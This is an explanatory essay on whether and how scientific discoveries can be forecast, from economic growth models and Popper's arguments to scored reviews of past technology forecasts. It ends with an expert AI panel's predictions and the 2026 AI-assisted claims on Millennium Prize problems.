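Having more ideas may also make research easier. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a model in which new ideas come from combining existing ones. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs and 20 can form 190, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs turned into new ideas each year, the stock of ideas would grow faster than exponentially.

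In Weitzman's model, this doesn't last, because people soon have more combinations than they can afford to develop. Growth then depends on the resources they put into research. It stays exponential if a country keeps investing the same share of its growing output and the cost of developing an idea doesn't keep rising. The 23-fold rise in American research effort is evidence against the second condition, since Bloom and colleagues adjusted for the rise in skilled workers' wages.

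Charles Jones later developed a model in which most combinations are poor and only the best one matters. He treats the quality of each combination as a random draw, so progress depends on how common exceptionally good combinations are. If they are common enough that every tenfold rise in the number tried improves the best one by the same percentage, exponential growth in the number tried is enough for exponential progress. If they are much rarer, the quality of the best one grows only with the logarithm of the number tried.

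Even in the second case, progress can be exponential. Someone who can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients has 2^*N* possible recipes. The table gives the approximate quality of the best recipe if it rises by 1 each time the number of recipes doubles.

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Quality of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 40 |
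| 80 | about 1 trillion trillion | 80 |

The number of recipes grows so quickly that it cancels out the logarithm, so the best quality rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, quality does too. But if each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, the number of researchers must also grow exponentially, as in the idea production function.

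The result also depends on people being able to find the best of all possible recipes, but nobody could test a trillion recipes individually. If researchers have to try them one at a time, the number they test grows only in proportion to cumulative effort, and the quality of the best one they find grows as the logarithm of that number.

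## Can discoveries be forecast, and how well have past forecasts done?

The idea production function gives the rate at which new ideas arrive, but not what they will be. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that nobody could ever predict their content. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history either. His target was theories such as Marxism, which claim to have found the laws of historical development.

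The argument depends mostly on its claim about knowledge. If knowledge grows, people will know things tomorrow that they don't know today. Anyone who could work out one of those things today would already know it, so the forecast would itself be the discovery. Popper applied this reasoning to calculating machines as well as scientists.

Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version about inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and by doing so invents the wheel, so nobody can invent it later.

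These arguments rule out fewer forecasts than they seem to. A forecaster can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. The Stone Age forecaster, for example, could have predicted that one person would soon be able to move a load that then took five. Forecasters can also predict a rate, as the Congressional Budget Office does when it expects 44 new drugs a year without naming them.

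Forecasters can sometimes predict even the content of a discovery, because people can describe an idea before they know whether it's true. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964, and others detected it in 2012. In between, anyone could forecast its discovery. MacIntyre's argument therefore works better for inventions, where a good description is most of the achievement, than for facts that someone has to test.

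Popper had a separate objection to extending trends. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, he argues that nobody can test a universal law on a single unique process. Watching one caterpillar carefully won't tell us that it will turn into a butterfly. The history of science is also a single process, so a forecaster who extends its trend has no other history to check it against. The objection is weaker for narrow targets, since forecasters can compare many drug trials or many generations of computer chips.

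Mises Wire, an online magazine, mentions the defense that Marx described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. Forecasters of discovery could defend themselves the same way, but nobody can score a forecast that describes a tendency without giving a date.

### Discoveries that people make more than once

The sociologist Robert Merton collected evidence that the timing of discoveries is partly predictable. He studied cases in which people working independently found the same thing at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. In a later example, two teams announced the same particle in November 1974. Merton thought such cases were the norm. He argued that many discoveries with one discoverer would have had several if the others hadn't dropped the work when they saw it had already been published.

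If he was right, the date of a discovery depends more on the state of the field than on any one person. Someone who saw that the necessary instruments and earlier results already existed could then forecast that a discovery was near.

But simultaneous discoveries don't show that any particular discovery was bound to happen. Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree. If 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, they will touch about 632 of them. About 264 of those, or 42%, will be touched by more than one man, while about 368 apples will not be touched at all. Chance alone can therefore make simultaneous discoveries common while leaving more than a third of the possible discoveries unmade. A forecaster could then predict the number of discoveries well, but not which ones they would be.

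The date of a discovery can also be ambiguous. Gregor Mendel published his rules of inheritance in 1866, but few scientists took notice until three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. A forecast made in 1860 that someone would find the rules by 1870 would have been correct, but hardly anyone would have known it until 1900.

### The 1964 Delphi survey

The best-known early attempt to put dates on discoveries came from RAND, a California research institute that began as the research arm of the US Air Force. Nicholas Rescher, who later proposed the logarithmic law, helped develop its method, the Delphi survey (Gordon, 2016, *The Delphi Method*). RAND's researchers wanted expert opinion without the problems of a meeting, where the loudest person may win and people dislike backing down in front of colleagues. So in a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary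 of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described a survey of this kind that looked up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. An average of 14.5 people per panel replied in each round.

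Gordon and Helmer accepted that they couldn't uncover unexpected breakthroughs, and said they could only narrow down the dates of developments that people could extrapolate from the present. They asked the science panel to name breakthroughs that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years, so most of the answers were goals, such as reliable weather forecasts, rather than ways to reach them. Popper's argument leaves this kind of forecast possible.

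The panel's first answers produced 49 items. For each one, the experts estimated the probability that it would happen in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to find the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance of having happened, and reported the median of those years. The table lists the medians for seven items, with Gordon's verdicts when he reviewed the survey decades later.

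| Item | Median date | Middle half of the answers | Gordon's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control by pill or other cheap means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Hit |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Hit |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Hit |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Miss |
| Limited control of the weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Miss |
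| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Miss |
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Hit |

The ranges show how much the experts disagreed with each other, not how unsure each of them was. Some answers also changed a lot between rounds. Over about four months, the median date for the personality drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. During that time, the panel's membership changed, and Gordon and Helmer reworded the question. They suspected that clearer wording had narrowed the range of answers but were even less sure why the median had moved.

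Gordon lists 13 hits and five misses in what he calls a cursory review. The misses include a crewed landing on Mars and a world population of less than 6 billion in 2000. All 13 hits are among the 19 items on the science panel's final list of 31 that have a median date of 2000 or earlier. Gordon counts three of the other six as misses and leaves out the remaining three, so his hit rate on these 19 items is 68% if the omitted items count as misses.

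That result is less impressive than it sounds. A median date is the date by which the typical expert thought an item had an even chance of happening, and more than half of the 19 medians fall before 1987. Well-calibrated experts would therefore have expected considerably more than half of the items to happen by 2000.

Some of the hits were also easy, such as the contraceptive pill, which had been on sale in the United States since 1960, four years before the report. Others came true much later than the experts expected. Automatic language translators are listed between items with median forecast dates of 1971 and 1975, but translation software took decades longer to become good enough for everyday use. Gordon's list has no column for dates, so a forecast that was right about the event but wrong by thirty years still counts as a hit.

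One of the three omitted items is a reform of physical theory that would clear up the confusion in "quantum relativity" and simplify the theory of particles. Its median forecast date lies between 1975 and 1983. The simplification arguably came on time, since physicists completed the Standard Model, a much simpler account of particles, in the 1970s. But they still haven't reconciled quantum theory with gravity, so the rest of the forecast hasn't come true.

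The other panels made larger mistakes. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, none of which has happened. The space panel had agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the space programme's firm timetable. But governments can change such a timetable, so experts who agree because of it can still be wrong.

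The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a sixth below the actual figure of roughly 6.1 billion. It expected about 8 billion in 2100. Bauman (2020) noted in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, on RAND's website, that the population had already reached 7.8 billion, about 80 years earlier than the panel expected. Gordon and Helmer had pointed out that the panel's forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. That extrapolation would have been more accurate for 2000. The population was growing by about 2% a year in the early 1960s, and growth at that rate from 1963 gives about 6.4 billion.

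RAND later published a severe criticism of its own method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. He also objected that apparent consensus may come from group pressure, since the experts see the majority's view before they answer again. So the narrowing of the 1964 survey's answers on hereditary defects, from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010, is not evidence that the experts were getting closer to the truth.

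Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971, and has gone back to check the old forecasts. Its evaluators sort topics into those that came about fully, partly or not at all. If 30% of topics came about fully and another 35% partly, the success rate could be either 30% or 65%, depending on whether the partly realized topics count as successes.

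### One hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the predictions from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant one that might still happen, and a 5 meant one that made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% of the predictions had an average grade of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate.

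The judges gave the four best grades to cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and uses of lasers. The four worst went to human hibernation (listed twice, for short and long periods), nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap missile defence. The judges agreed most about the clearly worded items and disagreed about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

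Kahn and Wiener said that for each item on their main list, one could find a responsible person who thought it very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. A more generous reading is that they gave most items a probability of perhaps 65% to 90%. But they also published a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, with odds ranging from 5 to 1 against to 5 to 1 on (a probability of 83%), so the items on the main list should have been more likely than that.

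On either reading, they were overconfident. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the 100 forecasts weren't independent. One mistaken assumption, for example that governments would keep spending heavily on space and nuclear technology, could have made many of the forecasts wrong at once.

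*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a Bell Labs summary by Albright, found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct. In every other field, including health, materials, defence, aerospace and transport, the figure was below about 50%. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already becoming more capable and steadily cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue.

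*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* reports a large difference in accuracy between forecasts about technologies that gather or process information and forecasts about those with physical effects. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked back at the futurology of the 1960s and concluded that electronics, an extraordinary sector, had misled people about how fast the rest of the world was changing.

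Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends of this kind, but it is hard to know which trends will last. By 1967, the speed of passenger aircraft had also been rising for decades, but it stopped rising soon afterwards. Transistor counts kept growing by 35% a year, but only because the industry expanded its research effort 18-fold. A forecaster in 1967 would have needed to foresee that people would keep paying for research on chips but not on supersonic airliners.

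### Methods and horizons

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) pooled technology forecasts from many sources in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they had shorter horizons. They were as likely to be too early as too late, which is surprising because people often accuse forecasters of optimism.

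Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The 1964 survey fits this pattern, because its experts correctly predicted translation software, but it arrived decades after their median date. Predicting only whether a discovery will happen is not much use to someone who wants to know the pace of discovery.

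*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a later study led by one of Fye's co-authors, examined forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects including technology, economics, population and energy. It collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, among them the 1964 Delphi survey and Kahn and Wiener's book, and 435 of these could be checked. Forecasts that extended trends were more accurate than those that relied on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Every method beat an uninformed guess. Unlike Fye's study, it found no difference in accuracy between forecasts ten years ahead and forecasts more than twenty years ahead.

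The scoring may partly explain why success rates seemed not to depend on the horizon. A forecast without an explicit range of dates counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could be wrong by three years and still succeed, while one made in 1964 for 2000 could be wrong by almost 11, so any year from 1990 to 2010 counted. An equal success rate for longer forecasts would therefore still mean larger errors in years.

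Events were sometimes defined generously as well. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010, which counts as true because somebody had built one. A forecast that they would be common by then would count as false. Most people who heard the first forecast in 1980 would probably have imagined something closer to the second.

### A date for a habitable planet

Samuel Arbesman, who measured the shrinking size of newly found minor planets and mammals, also made one of the few dated predictions of a specific discovery. In 2010, he and the astronomer Gregory Laughlin predicted when astronomers would announce the first potentially habitable planet with a mass similar to Earth's. They scored each known planet outside the solar system for habitability, with Earth-like conditions at the top of the scale. They tracked how the best score had improved over the years and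 extended the curve until it reached the top, which gave early May 2011 as the most likely date.

The prediction concerned a target rather than the content of the discovery, so Popper's argument doesn't count against it. It was also specific enough to test, and it was probably wrong. Days before the paper appeared, another team announced Gliese 581g, a planet that seemed to qualify, but later analyses cast doubt on its existence. In 2014, astronomers announced Kepler-186f, which is about the size of Earth and orbits where water could be liquid, but nobody has measured its mass. Proxima Centauri b followed in 2016, with a minimum mass slightly above Earth's.

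Depending on which planet counts as the discovery, the prediction was seven months late, three years early or five years early. An error of three to five years is fair for a method that used only a trend, though the forecast looked less than a year ahead. The case also shows how hard it is to write a resolution criterion for a discovery, even when the target is defined by mass and temperature.

### Forecasts that science was nearly finished

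Price forecast saturation in the size of science, but others have forecast that scientists would run out of important things to discover. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said it seemed probable that physicists had firmly established most of the grand underlying principles, and that future advances would lie in the sixth decimal place of their measurements. X-rays came the next year, followed by radioactivity, the electron, quantum theory and, in 1905, relativity.

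Michelson was more careful than people usually suggest when they cite this as the standard example of a foolish prediction. He said in the same speech that it was never safe to claim that physics had no more marvels in store. If "probable" meant 70%, a single failure wouldn't show that he was badly calibrated. Still, he had no sense of how close the change was, even though he was at the top of his field and his own experiment had produced one of the puzzles that relativity solved.

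The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that his field had solved its main problems and that progress in general was ending. Within a few years, biologists had learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, and soon afterwards to read its sequence. Stent could have replied that these were techniques and details that left the basic account of how DNA carries information intact, but biologists have also revised their idea of what a gene does, as the catalogue of inherited diseases shows.

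In *The End of Science* (1996), the science journalist John Horgan argued more broadly that scientists would go on filling in details but wouldn't produce more revolutions like those of Darwin or Einstein. Two years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which hardly anyone had expected and physicists still can't explain. Whether that counts as a revolution depends on the definition, which Horgan's book doesn't settle.

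He did better when he made a testable claim. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics such as string theory, and he won. The bet tested only a small part of his argument, because revolutionary discoveries in other areas of physics would not have affected the result.

Michelson, Stent and Horgan each used what people in their day could see to judge how much was left to discover, and Popper's argument applies fully to their forecasts. To know that few important discoveries remain, a forecaster would have to know what the remaining ones are. A forecast of slower progress avoids this problem if it relies on a measured trend, such as falling research productivity.

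### Why the record is weak evidence

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the record for it in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, and had commissioned the study by Mullins as part of this work. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from past forecasts, mainly because of how people had made and recorded them.

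Vague wording is the most obvious problem. The 1964 survey gave 1971 to 1991 as the period for a central data store with "wide access". As Muehlhauser points out, this could come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. He also asks whether "general immunization" meant one vaccine against everything or a vaccine against several diseases. Gordon counts that forecast as a miss, but under the second reading it was already true in 1964, because doctors were using combined vaccines by then.

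Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but their numbers differed substantially and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts of scientific discoveries are likely to be even harder to check, since no statistical office counts discoveries.

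Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check how well calibrated they were. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities.

A hit rate also means little without something to compare it with, and nobody knows whether 45% was a good score for Kahn and Wiener's list. A forecaster can raise the rate by predicting only safe things, such as that the world's population will stay above 5 billion. The obvious comparisons are with what ordinary educated people expected at the time or with a simple extrapolation of past trends, but hardly anyone recorded the public's expectations in 1964 or 1967. Mullins compared forecasts with uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing.

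Forecasters who grade themselves can be unintentionally lenient. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), a member of the team that made 107 forecasts about the year 2025 graded how those forecasts were doing. The best grade was for things that were already happening. The next was for things that were "coming soon", meaning closer to 2009 than to 2025, so giving that grade meant making another forecast. Most of the 107 were also background assumptions that the team had chosen because they seemed highly probable.

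Independent graders can be much stricter. Luu scored the predictions of several well-known futurists and gave Patrick Dixon an accuracy of 10%, though he considered Dixon better than the others at seeing the big picture. He found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score. A forecaster who makes specific claims can therefore score worse than one who makes safe or vague claims, and vague claims may not be scored at all.

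The forecasts people remember are also unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin. About 11 of them will get at least nine right. Forecasting will look easy if later writers mention only those 11, or impossible if they collect only the most embarrassing failures. Michelson's remark is probably famous because of what happened the following year. Many scientists must have said much the same about fields that then produced few discoveries, and few people quote them. Studies that score a whole list, as Albright did, avoid part of this problem, but somebody still had to choose which list to score.

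Long-range forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent studies usually had no plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with them ever checked them systematically. Gordon's review is a partial exception, but it is less than a page long.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock designed his research on political forecasts to avoid most of these faults. He asked experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. The forecasts looked up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, most of the "long-term" forecasts that had come due looked only three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked at the scores and found that the experts' accuracy had fallen towards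 chance by less than he had assumed, though people often cite the study as showing that it falls to chance within five years.

Tetlock's questions were about elections, borders and economies, so the results may not carry over to science. Discoveries could be easier to forecast because a field's instruments and budgets change slowly. They could also be harder because, unlike elections, they don't have a known date and a short list of possible outcomes.

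Some people defend long-range forecasts on grounds other than accuracy. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, argues that a forecast is useful if it helps planners separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly treats accuracy as desirable but not strictly necessary. This is reasonable for a government preparing for several possible futures, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to believe a forecast that a particular discovery, or a century's worth of them, will arrive by a given date.

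## How are forecasts of AI-era discovery made and scored?

Some recent forecasters have tried to avoid the faults of earlier forecasts by stating probabilities, fixing a resolution criterion for each question and planning from the start to score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute launched one such project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Philip Tetlock, who ran the study of political experts, is one of its authors.

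### The panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the panel's first three monthly surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 1,400 members of the American public also took part, as did 60 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and there are also prizes for accuracy.

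Panellists estimate the probability of an event for some questions and a quantity for others. For a quantity, they give a median and usually also the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. These ranges show how unsure each expert is, unlike those in the 1964 Delphi survey. Across the questions with ranges, 51% of the total spread comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from experts' own uncertainty.

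The participants weren't typical of the people the Institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for these differences and the results barely changed, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

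### What the panel expects of science

The second survey covered science and ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The table gives the experts' main forecasts.

| Forecast | Date | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves or substantially assists in solving a Millennium Prize problem | 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
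| | 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| | 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |
| Share of physics papers that are "AI-engaged" | 2030 | 25% | 15–50% |
| Share of materials science papers | 2030 | 30% | 15–60% |
| Share of medical papers | 2030 | 30% | 20–50% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 2030 | 5% | 2–10% |
| | 2040 | 25% | 10–50% |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Only one had been solved when the panel answered. Optimists pointed out that computers can check mathematical proofs. They also noted that the head of Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need "a year or year and a half". Sceptics replied that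 mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years and that the rest would need new concepts.

A paper counts as AI-engaged if its abstract contains at least one keyword related to current AI methods. About 3% of papers in the three fields met this test in 2022. A rise to 30% by 2030 would mean the share growing by about 33% a year, compared with 6% to 7% a year between 1985 and 2022. The share measures how widely researchers use AI, which is closer to research effort than to knowledge. Some panellists expected it to miss much of that use, because authors may stop mentioning AI once everyone uses it, much as they don't mention computers.

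The drug question covers drugs approved in the year before the target date. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its developers made significant use of AI in work that probably couldn't have happened without methods from after 2022. The median forecast for 2040 was 45% among superforecasters and 15% among the public. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts on this question, which was unusual. Because a few drugs bring in much of the revenue, a single AI-discovered blockbuster could make the forecast come true in a year when AI had contributed little to most new drugs. Whoever scores the question would also have to decide how much use of AI is "significant", and panellists already disagreed about that.

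### A share of the panel is not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI's progress. The institute's launch post instead reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI collapses years of research into days and weeks and independently develops cures for cancer.

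The experts' average answer doesn't measure how likely they thought the "rapid" scenario was. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and so saw no chance of a majority choosing it, would answer 23%. An expert who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would would also answer 23%. Panellists will also have to pick the closest of three descriptions, so many could choose "rapid" even if AI had not developed any cures for cancer.

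In comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics pointed out the confusion between shares and probabilities, and the Institute revised both the post and the report. One version of the report gives a 23% chance of the world "most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. That wording allows for an imperfect match but still presents a share of votes as a probability. The Millennium Prize forecasts don't have this problem because forecasters were asked directly for a probability.

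### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Clay's official statement gives four ways to win the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever, and the other two require an example of a breakdown, in which an outside force may push the fluid.

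On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an unreleased model's proof of a blowup in a fluid that starts at rest and is set moving by an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for about 88 hours. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which software can check that every step follows from earlier ones.

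Most experts had hoped for a blowup without an outside force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying "the Clay problem is settled, but the main problem" for the equations is not. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force, which has to follow a contrived formula unlike anything in nature.

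### Who got there first?

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released blowup proofs for several related equations, including those for a fluid without friction. Howlett explains that both they and OpenAI built on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

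Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account. The company says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It says it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and offered to publish at the same time as them and acknowledge their priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI also made clear that it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author with its own researchers, because he works for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher Buckmaster named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*.

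Buckmaster had kept drafts in Codex and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI first said its researchers and agents hadn't seen the work, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* quoted Buckmaster as saying he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

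The dispute matters more for credit than for the forecast, since both teams relied heavily on AI. But it does affect how much the result shows about what AI can do alone, because the agents started from a method that people had developed, and their operators chose the problem after hearing that someone had solved it. Such a rumour is valuable because it gives a research team reason to think the effort won't be wasted.

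### Who has checked it?

A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's Lean code didn't match the proof in its paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. On this account, the written proof is less certain than the one in Lean.

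By late November, AI systems had produced or helped with claims on three of the six remaining problems.

| Claim | Announced | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Passed Lean; Hansen's team thinks the code is right but doesn't match the paper; Clay is reviewing it |
| Yang–Mills theory exists, the first half of that problem (OpenAI) | 26 October | A committee of five outside physicists accepted the Lean code on 10 November |
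| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof on 21 November |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI) | 20 November | Nobody can check it fully until the authors release a file of numerical data |

The Yang–Mills result doesn't count as a solution, because the second half of the problem, the "mass gap", is still open. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off".

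Reports about the Riemann proof disagree. The developers of Lean and the organisation that supports its mathematical library jointly said that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) said that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the code states the real problem. The joint statement is direct evidence, so the later article probably overlooked it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98% or 99% confident in the proof.

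Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they wanted a proof to show them why. A forecast that the problem will be solved can therefore come true before anyone understands it much better.

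### Does the claim meet the criterion?

Clay will consider a solution for the prize only after two years have passed since its publication and mathematicians have broadly accepted it, according to Hindustan Times. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof in December 2026, the institute couldn't consider it before December 2028. The only earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the solution's publication. On 11 September, Clay said the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

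OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, so a forecast that depended on the award might never come true. LEAP's question was instead about solving the problem. One panellist noted that the question's criteria require a contribution "likely not producible without AI".

A model produced the forced Navier–Stokes proof, which goes well beyond assistance, and the official problem allows the force. The Riemann proof perhaps fits "substantially assist" better, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. If either proof holds up, the answer for 2030 should be yes. The weakest point is whether people would have managed without AI, which nobody can observe. Mathematicians would very likely have found a forced blowup eventually, so the criterion makes more sense if it means "not at around the same time".

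Other forecasters chose criteria that could give different answers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) depended only on who solved the next problem. In November 2025, the forecast was 38%. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median date was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

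### What one surprise says about calibration

A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table applies this method to the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of forecasts by LEAP's experts that an AI system would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance was 20% | Average score if the true chance was 50% |
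|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last two columns, the forecaster who gave the true chance has the best average score, so over many questions forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. On a single question, if the event happens, whoever gave the higher probability scores better. The median expert would then score 0.64, worse than someone who said 50% without thinking. But events that deserve a 20% probability happen one time in five, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also score 0.64 each time one happens.

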